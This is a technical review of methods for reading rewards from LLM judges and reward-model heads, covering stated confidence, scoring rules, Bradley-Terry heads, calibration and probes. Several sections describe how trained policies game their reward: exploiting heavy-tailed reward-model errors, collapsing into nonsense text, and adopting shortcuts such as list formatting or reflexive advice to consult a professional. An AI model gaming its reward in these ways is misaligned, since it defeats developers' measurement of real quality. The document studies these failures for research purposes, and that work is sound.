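The most direct method is to ask the evaluator for a "yes" or "no" verdict and the probability that the solution is correct in the same prompt. A developer can instead ask for the probability in a second message, which requires another short call. A third option is to drop the verdict and ask for a score out of ten. Dividing an 8 by ten gives a reward of 0.8, but a quality score of 8 doesn't mean that the solution has an 80% chance of being correct. The evaluator can also choose a phrase such as "almost certain" or "likely", which the developer converts to a number.

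Asking a judge for its confidence is most useful when the judge reasons before giving a verdict. After a chain of thought, the verdict token's probability is nearly always close to 0 or 1, but a judge that has found one doubtful step can still write "yes, 65%". Sampling several verdicts and taking a vote could recover similar information, but it would take several times as much compute.

### Round numbers and ties

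Models asked how confident they are tend to repeat a few numbers and rarely give one like 65. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) had six models answer exam questions, school maths problems and questions about common misconceptions, and rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 numbers, and its three most common ones made up 78 to 92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated 68% of its answers at 100, and 79% of those were right. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and 85% of those answers were right.

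This bunching produces ties. If a judge gives 100 to 68% of solutions, two solutions picked at random will both get 100 about 47% of the time. Answers to the same prompt resemble each other, so ties within a GRPO group are probably even more common. Dai and Wang ran their models at temperature zero. Sampling would spread the ratings somewhat, but some of that spread would be noise.

Rating confidence from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 100 helps a little, separating right answers from wrong ones better for every model. On a measure where 1 means that the ratings lose none of the available information, GPT-5.2's score rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and Llama 4 Maverick's from 0.82 to 0.89. A scale from 0 to 5 was too coarse. When the bottom of the scale was raised to 60, the ratings stayed near the top, which suggests that the models favour certain numbers regardless of what those numbers mean on the scale.

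### The early case for asking

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) make the best-known argument for stated confidence. They wanted a substitute for token probabilities, which RLHF can make overconfident and which many providers don't return. They tested five models on 1,000 trivia questions, 1,000 science questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions.

The table gives the calibration error (ECE), averaged here over the three datasets. The first column measures confidence as the share of ten samples that gave the model's most common answer. The second uses a prompt that asks for one guess and its probability. The third uses a prompt that asks for four guesses, each with a probability, and takes the most probable one.

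| Model | Share of ten samples | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.282 | 0.230 | 0.107 |
| GPT-4 | 0.247 | 0.192 | 0.098 |
| Claude 1 | 0.241 | 0.251 | 0.199 |
| Claude 2 | 0.226 | 0.207 | 0.131 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.274 | 0.218 | 0.135 |

Asking for four guesses gave the lowest average error for every model. Tian and colleagues compare this to the psychological finding that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. The prompts may also have changed the models' answers, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the readout. Most of the models didn't return token probabilities, so the baseline is a vote frequency and the comparison doesn't directly test token probabilities.

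On the science questions, GPT-3.5's calibration error was also lower when it gave the probability along with its answer (0.234) than when it gave the probability in a second message (0.340). Chain-of-thought prompts didn't help. Phrases expressing confidence worked about as well as numbers, especially when the developers set each phrase's value from the model's actual accuracy. On the science questions, this gave GPT-3.5 an error of 0.064, compared with 0.166 when the values came from a survey of 123 people.

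The results for Llama-2-70B-Chat, the only open model, were mixed. Its stated confidence had a lower calibration error than sampling on all three datasets. But after Tian and colleagues rescaled both scores with a fitted temperature, the one-guess prompt had a worse Brier score than sampling on trivia (0.186 against 0.156) and a better one on misconceptions (0.266 against 0.396). Stated confidence was also worse than sampling for choosing which answers to keep on the trivia and science questions, which would matter for best-of-N.

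### When agreement works better

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, favoured measuring confidence by agreement among samples. Across eight datasets, the average AUROC of stated confidence was 0.63 for GPT-4 and between 0.51 and 0.56 for four other models, where 0.50 is chance. Good calibration could hide this weakness. With a chain-of-thought prompt, GPT-4 solved 93.6% of school maths problems in one set and stated 100% confidence every time. Its calibration error was only 0.064, but its confidence could not separate right answers from wrong ones.

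GPT-3.5 then reasoned before answering, and its stated confidence was compared with the agreement among five sampled answers. Using agreement instead of stated confidence raised the average AUROC over five datasets from 0.564 to 0.730 and lowered the calibration error from 0.250 to 0.187, but took five runs instead of one. The AUROC rose from 0.548 to 0.927 on school maths, but only from 0.598 to 0.608 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of inference.

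The two studies may differ largely because they used different types of question. Faulty arithmetic can produce many different wrong numbers, so disagreement between samples is a good sign of error. Most of Tian and colleagues' questions tested factual recall, where a model that has absorbed a common misconception may repeat it in every sample. A judge's verdict is more like a StrategyQA answer, because every mistaken run on a wrong solution ends in the same word, "yes". The large gain on school maths is therefore unlikely to carry over to a yes-or-no judge.

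Combining the two signals didn't reliably help. With GPT-4, weighting each sampled answer by its stated confidence improved the AUROC on five of six datasets but lowered it from 0.844 to 0.410 on school maths, so the average stayed at 0.669. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), a smaller and more recent test, also found no clear winner. On 50 hard science questions, GPT-4.1-mini's agreement across samples had the highest rank correlation with correctness, while its stated confidence worked best for choosing which answers to withhold. With so few questions, chance could explain either result.

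### The same answers, a different winner

The result of comparing stated confidence with token probabilities can also depend on the prompt under which the researcher reads the probabilities. In Kim and Kang's fixed-answer experiment, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702, which was better than the token score after the bare question (0.568) but worse than the token score after the original prompt (0.757). In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, changing the prompt clearly reversed which signal ranked the answers better.

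The token score is the average probability the model assigns to the answer's tokens after a given text. After a bare question about the capital of France, the model might start a full sentence, so "Paris" gets a low probability even if the model knows the answer. An instruction to give only a short guess makes "Paris" much more likely. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt. The instruction to give a short answer, rather than the request to state confidence, caused most of the change in ranking.

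Which prompt gives the lower calibration error also depends on the model's accuracy. An average score of 0.149 is close to an accuracy of 20%, and 0.732 is close to 70%. The token score was usually better calibrated after the original prompt when accuracy was above 50%, but never when accuracy was below 50%.

Judges may be less sensitive to prompt changes because they choose from a few fixed verdicts. When Kim and Kang's models answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, changing the prompt moved the AUROC comparison by only 0.043 on average and never reversed it. A developer should still read token probabilities under the exact prompt the judge will use in training.

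### Asking judges about other models' work

Hsiao tested judges directly by having up to 18 models grade summaries, chat answers and factual claims. Each judge gave a True/False verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100. Hsiao also warned the judge in the prompt that it had been overconfident in the past, and told it to argue for "True" and then for "False" before deciding. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 on factual claims, these additions cut the calibration error from 0.089 to 0.038. The longer prompt made older models such as GPT-4o less accurate, but not newer ones.

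Hsiao compared stated confidence with the expected score from token probabilities on four OpenAI models. On summaries, stated confidence agreed more closely with human ratings in each newer model, while the expected score's agreement fluctuated. With the GPT-5 models, agreement also fell less for stated confidence on more subjective criteria. These results are a reason not to rely on the older ones that favoured expected scores. But the two methods also used different prompts. The model was asked for a rating in the token method and for a verdict after a two-sided argument in the stated-confidence method.

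Small models did much worse when Kim and Kang gave them answers to rate. A correct reference answer received only 0.056 more confidence than another model's plausible wrong answer to the same question. The correct answer scored higher in 32% of pairs, tied in 46% and scored lower in 22%. If a tie counts as half, accuracy is 55%, only slightly better than chance.

On trivia questions, replacing one correct form of an answer with the dataset's standard form raised the judges' confidence by 0.114, about twice the average gap between right and wrong answers. A policy trained against such a judge could gain more reward from adopting the standard wording than from correcting a mistake. The judges were also slightly more confident in their own wrong answers than in other models' wrong answers. They had 7 to 9 billion parameters and did not reason before judging, so a stronger judge may do better.

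### Why the Brier rule favours honest numbers

A developer who knows which answers are correct can train the judge to state better probabilities. The judge's training reward must then be one that it can't raise by exaggerating. (The policy's reward is separate, and is still the number that the judge states.)

Suppose an answer has probability p of being correct and the judge states q. Under the Brier rule, the judge's penalty is (1 − q)² if the answer is correct and q² if it is wrong. The expected penalty is

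p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only (q − p)² depends on q, so the average penalty is lowest when q equals p. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. If p is 0.70, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 0.70, 0.27 for stating 0.95, and 0.30 for stating 1. If the penalty were the unsquared distance between q and the outcome, it would average 0.42 for stating 0.70 and 0.30 for stating 1, so exaggerating would lower the penalty.

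The Brier rule also rewards telling good answers from bad ones. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) gives the standard decomposition:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

The calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated confidence and the fraction of answers with that confidence that are correct. Resolution is how much that fraction varies from one stated confidence to another, so a judge that gives every answer the same confidence has no resolution, even if it is well calibrated. Uncertainty is the variance of the outcomes, which the judge can't change.

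Other proper rules have the same optimum, but training with them can produce different models. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used five proper rules to train models to forecast real events. The model trained with the Brier rule had the highest AUROC, while the one trained with the logarithmic rule had the lowest calibration error.

### Training models to state their confidence

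*ConfTuner* applies the Brier rule to the probabilities of the confidence tokens. In this method, by Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, a model answers a question and then states its confidence from 0 to 100. Finetuning minimizes

Σ wᵢ · (y − i/100)²,

where wᵢ is the model's probability of writing the number i, and y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The expected loss is a weighted average of the Brier penalties for all 101 numbers, so it is lowest when all the weight is on the number closest to the true probability.

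Li and colleagues trained three models on 2,000 questions that require several steps of reasoning. The table shows averages over that dataset and four others.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.277 | 0.108 | 0.592 | 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.378 | 0.287 | 0.616 | 0.686 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.439 | 0.188 | 0.522 | 0.681 |

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used reinforcement learning to train the answer and the confidence together. Their reward is

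R = y − (q − y)².

With the Brier penalty alone, a model could avoid any loss by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Adding y fixes this by making the expected reward p² − (q − p)². For any answer, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating the true probability (q = p), and that reward is highest for the answer most likely to be correct.

The logarithmic rule doesn't work here because its penalty has no upper limit. The penalty is −log q for a correct answer and −log(1 − q) for a wrong one. With honest ratings, an answer that has a 50% chance of being correct would get an average reward of 0.50 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is less than the reward of 0 for an answer that is certain to be wrong.

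Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on multi-step questions, some with key evidence missing. Compared with a reward for correctness alone, their reward lowered the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 and raised the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69. Accuracy was about the same, at 62.1% with their reward and 63.0% with the correctness reward. On six other datasets, the calibration error fell from 0.46 to 0.21, which is still high. Extra reasoning helped less than the reward did. Telling the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number lowered its calibration error on the training task only to 0.34.

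### Numbers that the model never tries

Reinforcement learning can only reward numbers the model writes. Wang, Luo and colleagues found in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) that three open models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses. When they trained one of these models, Qwen3-8B, with Damani and colleagues' reward, its calibration error fell but its AUROC didn't improve.

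The gradient for each number is provably proportional to the model's current probability of writing it. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being correct, and the model states 0.95 in 99% of samples and 0.30 in the other 1%. The gradient towards 0.30 is then about 25 times smaller than if the two numbers were equally likely. If GRPO samples in groups of eight, 92% of the groups would not contain 0.30.

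Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a stage of supervised finetuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times. The target confidence for each response is the average of two numbers, the share of the 50 responses that were correct and the response's own score (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). If 30% of the responses to a question are correct, the target is 0.65 for each correct response and 0.15 for each wrong one. These targets average 0.30, the model's success rate on the question, but are still higher for correct responses than for wrong ones.

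Because many questions are very easy or very hard, 61% of these targets are exactly 0 or 1. CalibSFT therefore uses the same number of training examples for each target value, so that training covers the whole scale. CalibSFT trains the model's stated confidence on all responses but its reasoning only on correct ones, so the model doesn't learn to repeat its mistakes.

Starting from CalibSFT raised the average AUROC and lowered the average calibration error of all five reinforcement-learning methods tested. With Damani and colleagues' reward, the calibration error fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on eight maths datasets and from 0.312 to 0.182 on eight general ones. The AUROC rose from 0.824 to 0.863 on the maths datasets and from 0.694 to 0.713 on the general ones. The supervised stage alone wasn't enough, since it left the AUROC on the general datasets at 0.612, below the untrained model's 0.657.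 That stage also gave the model extra training, so better exploration may not explain the whole gain.

After this training, a fine scale worked well. On maths, two-decimal probabilities had an AUROC of 0.863, compared with 0.841 for whole numbers from 0 to 9 and 0.796 for the words "low", "medium" and "high".

### From a model's own answers to another model's

These training experiments mostly measured a model's confidence in its own answers. The argument for proper scoring rules also applies to judges, and is simpler for them because a judge doesn't choose the answer it rates, so it can't lower its penalty by picking one that is clearly wrong. A developer could therefore use the Brier rule without the correctness bonus, or use the logarithmic rule.

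There is less evidence that the trained skill carries over. Li and colleagues had their finetuned Llama model rate GPT-4o's answers and compared its ratings with GPT-4o's own. Averaged over five datasets, the Llama model's calibration error was 0.097, against 0.164 for GPT-4o, and its AUROC was 0.628, against 0.595. But about three-quarters of the AUROC gain came from one dataset, StrategyQA, and each of the others gained less than 0.02. The finetuning mostly improved the scale of the ratings, and scale matters less for a training method that uses only their order.

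Damani and colleagues also trained a second model, a grader, to predict whether the first model's answers were correct. On maths, the grader's AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.67 for the first model's stated confidence, and their calibration error was the same. But when they trained both models on the multi-step questions and tested them on other datasets, the grader's AUROC was 0.58, compared with 0.68 for stated confidence. The grader output a probability directly instead of writing one, so the comparison changed both the readout and the model giving the rating.

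## What does a reward-model head measure?

A reward-model head measures whatever its training labels record, usually which of two answers people prefer or whether an answer is correct. In both cases, the raw score has no upper limit. Preference scores become less reliable at high values, which is where training pushes the policy.

### From comparisons to scores

The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a positive strength s. The probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is A's share of the combined strength, s_A / (s_A + s_B). Scores can be negative, so let s = e^r, where r is the score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_A) gives

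P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B),

where σ is the logistic function. The maths solution in the opening example scored 2.1. If another solution to the same problem scores 0.7, the gap is 1.4, and the first solution should win 80% of comparisons.

According to Lambert, the head usually reads the hidden state at the answer's last token. Training minimizes −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where r is the head's score for an answer. When the two scores differ by 1.4, the loss is 0.22 if the answer people chose scores higher and 1.62 if the rejected one does. The gradient is also four times as large in the second case.

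The loss depends only on the gap between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so each prompt's zero point is arbitrary. If a head added 5 to the score of every answer to a geometry problem and subtracted 3 from the score of every answer to an algebra problem, the loss would not change, but a score of 2.1 could be poor for geometry and excellent for algebra.

Comparisons can determine the scale of the scores, because doubling both scores in the example would raise the predicted win rate from 80% to 94%. But this requires repeated comparisons of the same pair, or many similar ones. If each pair has a single label and the head is flexible enough to fit every label, the loss keeps falling as the score gaps grow, and every prediction moves towards 0 or 1. Lambert notes that developers usually train on the data only once, to avoid overfitting.

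The model also assumes that a single score per answer explains every comparison. If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, each score gap is about 1.4. The gaps add up to 2.8, so under the model A must beat C 94% of the time. Raters who look for accuracy in one comparison and tone in another may not fit this pattern.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, prove that a neural network trained with the Bradley-Terry model can approximate the true reward up to an additive constant. They also question whether that model is necessary, and find that reward models trained as classifiers are an effective alternative.

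### What the labels record

The main kinds of head differ in their labels and their training loss.

| Head | Label | Loss | What the output means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | Which of two answers a rater chose | −log σ(gap) | A gap is the log-odds of winning |
| Correctness | Correct or incorrect | Cross-entropy | A score is the log-odds of being correct |
| Rating | A number | Squared error | A score is the expected rating |
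| Distribution | A rating level | Depends on the method | Each level has its own probability |

A preference head can easily learn something other than quality. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) trained heads on pairs of Reddit stories, counting the one with more upvotes as better. That story was also the longer one in 65% of pairs. A head trained on the uncorrected pairs preferred the longer story in most cases, so the final training set balances the lengths.

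Wang and colleagues point out in their work on transforming rewards that cross-entropy, like the Brier rule, is a proper scoring rule, so a correctness head's optimal output is the log-odds that the answer is good. What counts as correct still depends on the label, and many correctness heads are trained on labels based only on the final answer. A solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning then counts as a success.

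Some of these heads make a prediction at every token, so the developer has to combine them. If two tokens have scores of 4 and −2, averaging the scores and then applying the logistic function gives 0.73. Applying the function to each score first and then averaging the results gives 0.55.

A process reward model scores each step of a solution. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu et al., 2025) distinguishes two kinds of step label. One records whether the step itself is correct, and the other estimates how likely the solution is to succeed from that point.

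The second probability depends on which model finishes the solution. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found that process reward models consistently overestimate the chance of success, especially when a weaker model writes the solution or the problems are hard. Their estimates don't account for which model is writing, so an estimate that is accurate for a strong model is too high for a weak one. Recalibrating the reward models for each solution-writing model brought the average error close to zero.

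A distribution head can represent uncertainty about a single answer's quality, which is lost if only the expected rating is reported. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the Bradley-Terry model is a special case of this approach. If the difference in quality between two answers follows a logistic distribution with mean μ and spread s, the first answer is preferred with probability σ(μ/s). Setting μ to the score gap and s to 1 gives the Bradley-Terry formula, which therefore assumes the same spread for every pair.

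### Calibration on pairs and at the top of the scale

A preference head makes predictions about pairs, so researchers test its calibration on pairs. *RewardUQ* (2026), for example, compares predicted probabilities with win rates within each bin.

Heads can do well on this test after a simple correction. *WildReward* (2026) trained a reward model with ordinal regression, which predicts ordered rating levels, and turned the score gap between two answers into a confidence, σ(a · gap + b). It fitted a and b on half of a public benchmark and measured a calibration error of 2.76% on the other half. This shows that the gaps contained good information about confidence, though the raw gaps may have been on the wrong scale. Both halves came from the same benchmark, so the result is weak evidence of how well calibrated the confidence would be for a policy whose answers are changing.

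*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined calibration during training. It compared the head's probability that the policy's answer would beat one from the starting model with the win rate according to a separate judge, DeepSeek-V3. The two rose together until the head's probability reached about 0.8, but the relationship weakened above that.

Thin data are a likely cause. People compared answers from earlier models, so few training pairs contain answers that score as high as those the policy learns to write. Extreme probabilities also take many labels to estimate. An answer that beats a reference 99% of the time loses 10 comparisons in 1,000, and one that wins 99.9% of the time loses one, so a single label per pair can barely distinguish them. But the high scores in this experiment came from policies trained to raise the score, so reward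 hacking probably contributed too.

*LitBench* tests a reward-model head at the extremes of its scores, without training a policy. Its best head agreed with Reddit users' preferences on 78% of held-out pairs. Fein and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and asked people to compare the head's highest-scoring story with its lowest-scoring one. The gap between those two should be the largest in each set, yet people preferred the highest-scoring story only 56.4% of the time. The readers were paid crowd-workers and the stories were AI-written, so a difference in taste or style may explain part of the drop.

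### Why an unbounded score can defeat the penalty

The usual penalty for moving away from the reference model is based on the KL divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for an answer to the reference model's, averaged over the policy's answers.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail completely if the head occasionally makes enormous errors. The paper writes the reward as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is the head's error. The penalty can fail when X is heavy-tailed, which means that the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t.

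Suppose a policy matches the reference model, except that 1% of its answers have an error of at least 1,000. Its average reward rises by at least about 10. If the chance of an error of at least t under the reference model is 1/t², or one in a million here, the KL divergence is only about 0.08. If the policy instead had errors of at least 100,000 in 0.01% of its answers, the reward would rise by at least as much, but the divergence would fall to about 0.001. With an exponential tail, where the chance is e^−t, the divergence would be about 10 in both cases.

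If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can get an arbitrarily high reward while staying almost identical to the reference model, so its true quality barely changes. If quality and errors are independent and both light-tailed, the penalty for diverging from the reference model works, and relaxing it can raise true quality without limit.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model with the larger one. Most of the score distributions looked like a bell curve, though the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model scored too highly. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have added about 0.02 to the average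 reward at a KL divergence of 13.35, which is a very small gain for that much divergence.

This failure was therefore unlikely with those two models. But light-tailed scores are only evidence that the errors are light-tailed, not proof, and real errors are probably not independent of quality. An ordinary head can still reward padding or flattery without producing an enormous score.

A bounded reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure if the bound applies to each answer. Bounding the average reward doesn't help, because a few enormous scores can still raise the average.

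### Turning a score into a bounded reward

The Bradley-Terry formula suggests a natural bound. The developer samples a reference answer to the same prompt, scores it, and uses

reward = σ(r − r_ref).

This reward is the predicted probability that the policy's answer would beat the reference answer. It can be read as a probability because the unknown constant for the prompt cancels. The solution that scored 2.1 gets a reward of 0.71 if the reference solution scored 1.2, and 0.29 if the reference scored 3.0.

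Fu and colleagues proposed this reward. Wang and colleagues had earlier used its logarithm, log σ(r − r_ref), which has an upper limit of zero but no lower limit. They set r_ref to the score of a canned refusal when training for harmlessness, and to a score that only about 15% of the starting model's answers would exceed when training for helpfulness. This log reward rises almost linearly with the score below the reference and flattens out above it.

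Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 policy on the raw score and on the transformed score, at several penalty strengths. The transformed score gave higher win rates at every distance from the starting model, measured by both a larger reward model and a prompted PaLM 2 judge. Policies trained on the raw score learned two shortcuts, formatting helpful answers as lists and answering sensitive questions by telling people to consult a professional. Both were much less common with the transformed score.

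The reference matters as much as the log-sigmoid. Subtracting the reference without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected, because shifting all of a prompt's rewards by the same constant doesn't change the best policy. Applying the log-sigmoid without a reference made the results worse, because a reward of zero doesn't mean the same thing on every prompt. The log-sigmoid flattens above zero, so it could flatten too early on one prompt and never on another.

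Fu and colleagues compared several rewards using the same small policy, Gemma2-2B, and the same reward model. They trained with PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm in which a second network, the critic, learns to predict the reward. The table shows results after one pass through the data. DeepSeek-V3 judged each trained model's answers against the starting model's, and the win rates are adjusted for answer length.

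| Reward | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate (%) | MT-Bench score (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no PPO | 50.0 | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1 | 1.93 |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0 | 1.26 |
| Score rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0 | 4.88 |
| log σ(r − r_ref) | 47.6 | 4.82 |
| σ(r − r_ref) | 70.8 | 5.06 |

Training on the raw score led to a collapse. When asked to help with a presentation on computer chips in aerospace, one policy wrote nearly meaningless strings of technical and cosmic-sounding words. Clipping didn't help, probably because its limits followed the running mean and so rose with the policy's scores.

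These results exaggerate how much the sigmoid improves the best available policy, because each method's score comes from the end of training, long after the raw-score run had begun to fail. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their method has little effect on the best checkpoint, meaning the best copy of the policy saved at any point in training. Its main benefit is that the policy stays good for longer, so the developer doesn't have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

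The sigmoid's benefit also depends on the model and the algorithm. With PPO on a second dataset, raw scores sharply lowered the win rates of Gemma2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and the sigmoid prevented this, but Qwen3-4B was stable either way. The sigmoid made less difference with GRPO, which has no critic and already rescales the rewards in each group. Llama finished with a win rate of about 0.62 with the sigmoid and 0.52 without it, while Qwen finished slightly higher with raw scores (0.84) than with the sigmoid (0.81).

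### Heads, verdict tokens and the answer's own probability

A head and an answer-token probability are close relatives. A language model computes each token's logit by multiplying the final hidden state h by a list of weights u for that token. The normalized probability of "yes" is therefore

σ((u_yes − u_no) · h),

which has the same form as a head's score passed through the logistic function. The weights differ, because a model learns u by predicting text and a head learns its weights from labels. The hidden state differs too, since the judge has read a question about the answer as well as the answer itself.

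A third option is to use the probability of the answer's own text. DPO trains a policy whose preference for an answer y to a prompt x is β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), where π(y|x) is the answer's probability under the policy and π_ref(y|x) is its probability under the reference model. This number can serve as a reward without an extra layer, so researchers call such a model an implicit reward model.

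In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared implicit reward models with reward-model heads. The comparison is unusually clean because both kinds started from the same language models and used the same data and loss. The table shows how often each kind ranked pairs of answers correctly, averaged over six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

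| Training data | Test data | Head (%) | Implicit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Similar chat | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | Chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Maths | Similar maths | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Maths | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The heads performed much better than the implicit models when familiar content was reworded. They had no such advantage on new subjects, and the implicit models trained on chat did better on maths and code.

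The training updates explain the sensitivity to wording. An update to a reward-model head raises the score of any answer whose hidden state is closer to the chosen answer's than to the rejected one's. Hidden states tend to reflect meaning, so a paraphrase of the chosen answer usually gains as well. An update to an implicit reward model raises the probability of the particular tokens in the chosen answer, which can lower the probability of synonyms that could have appeared in the same positions.

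In a simple test of this account, Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of model to prefer four sentences expressing agreement over four expressing disagreement. Both ranked the original sentences perfectly. On paraphrases, the heads were still right every time, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time, nearly always reversing the order.

A competing explanation is that an implicit model has to learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. Razin and colleagues tested this with a puzzle whose solution is a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. An implicit model recognized valid routes 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than a head did, but couldn't produce any.

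They also tested a model that answers whether a response is good, using the probability of "Yes" as the reward. Their main conclusions about heads held for this readout too. So whether a readout judges an answer or measures how likely its text is seems to matter more than whether the judgment comes from a new layer or a vocabulary token.

*LitBench* supports the same conclusion. Its best head and its best model trained to output a single token, "A" or "B", both agreed with readers about 78% of the time. They used different base models, Llama for the head and Qwen for the token model. The strongest judge not trained for the task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with readers 73% of the time.

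### Heads against judges that reason

Training the *LitBench* judges to write a chain of thought lowered their agreement with readers to 72%. Fein and colleagues trained them on explanations written by GPT-4.1 and took one verdict per pair at temperature zero, so better explanations, or an average over several verdicts, might have closed the gap. The reasoning judges also improved with size, up to 74%, while the single-token judges hardly changed.

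On reasoning tasks the pattern tends to reverse. Liu and colleagues conclude from existing comparisons that judges writing out an evaluation typically beat heads built on the same base model, especially when choosing among sampled solutions. A judge can find an arithmetic error by checking the work in writing, but there may be no similar check to settle which of two stories is more enjoyable.

Most of that evidence concerns fixed answers. In *RLLM*, Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues used both kinds of reward model to train a policy, Qwen3-1.7B. They trained it on 3,000 maths problems whose answers a simple program can't check, and gave the reward models no reference answers. The judges reasoned and then wrote a score. The table shows the policy's average accuracy on five maths competitions.

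| Source of the reward | Readout | Parameters (billions) | Policy accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | – | 35.2 |
| Athene-RM | Head | 8 | 29.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Head | 8 | 36.0 |
| AceMath-RM | Head | 7 | 36.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Written score | 8 | 35.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Written score | 1.7 | 38.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | Written score | 32 | 41.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Written score | 120 | 41.3 |
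| Qwen3-32B, trained as a judge | Written score | 32 | 43.4 |

The best reasoning judge beat the best head by 7.3 points, but it was four times as large and had trained on answers from the same policy, labelled by GPT-OSS-120B. Skywork's head, built on Llama-3.1-8B, and the prompted Llama model of the same size are the closest to a matched pair, and they produced almost equal policies. Qwen3-1.7B beat all the heads despite being much smaller, which suggests that skill at reasoning mattered more than the written format. The study doesn't include the right comparison, which would be a head on Qwen3-32B trained on the same labelled answers.

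Training data also had a large effect. When Whitehouse and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter judge on answers from other models, it became more accurate on those answers, but the improvement didn't carry over to the policy. A head trained on other models' answers may have the same problem.

On open-ended instructions, the policy trained with the small Qwen judge, which compared answers in pairs, had a length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate of 43.9%, against 43.0% for the policy trained with the best head. On creative writing, the policy trained with one of the heads did slightly better than the judge's, 15.8% against 14.7%.

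### Critiques and probes

Some reward models write a critique of the answer, and a head then computes a score from the hidden state at the end of the critique. This score, r(x, y, c), depends on the critique c as well as on the prompt x and the answer y.

A reward-model head could avoid the near-certainty of verdict tokens after reasoning. Training it on correct and incorrect answers can encourage it to learn how often different kinds of critique are right, so it could give a hesitant critique 0.35 and a decisive one 0.02.

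The head may also learn to ignore the critique, as the hybrid model in the DeepSeek experiments largely did. Such a model takes as much compute to run as a reasoning judge but may improve little on a plain head.

A linear probe is a cheaper way to read a judge's hidden state. The judge stays unchanged, and the developer fits only

p = σ(w · h + b),

where h is a hidden state and w and b are learned from labelled examples. Liu and colleagues list hidden states with 4,096 numbers for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, so a probe of this kind has just 4,097 adjustable values. Training an ordinary reward model usually changes the whole language model as well as the head.

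*Calibrating LLM Judges* fits probes to the middle layers of judge models, using cases where the right verdict is known. Each probe estimates p, the probability that the judge's verdict is right. To use this as a reward, a developer would take p after a favourable verdict and 1 − p after an unfavourable one.

The agreement test by Razin and colleagues shows why such a small readout can work. In the hidden states of unmodified language models, they found the direction that best separated agreement from disagreement in the original sentences. The same direction ranked all the paraphrased pairs correctly for instruction-tuned models, and about 97% of them for base models. But agreement and disagreement are easy to tell apart, and a subtle error in a proof may not correspond to any single direction.

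Probes need access to the judge's hidden states. They also need verdicts known to be right, so they suit maths better than essays. Finetuning can change what the hidden states contain, so a developer who retrains the judge may have to refit the probe.

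## How does finetuning change what each readout says?

Three things can change how often a judge is right when it reports a probability of 0.9. First, most judges began as chat assistants, and assistant training tends to leave models overconfident. Second, a developer may then finetune the judge for grading, which can reduce this overconfidence. Third, the policy's answers may drift away from those the developer tested the judge on, so a calibrated judge can become miscalibrated even if the judge itself doesn't change.

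### Calibration before and after assistant training

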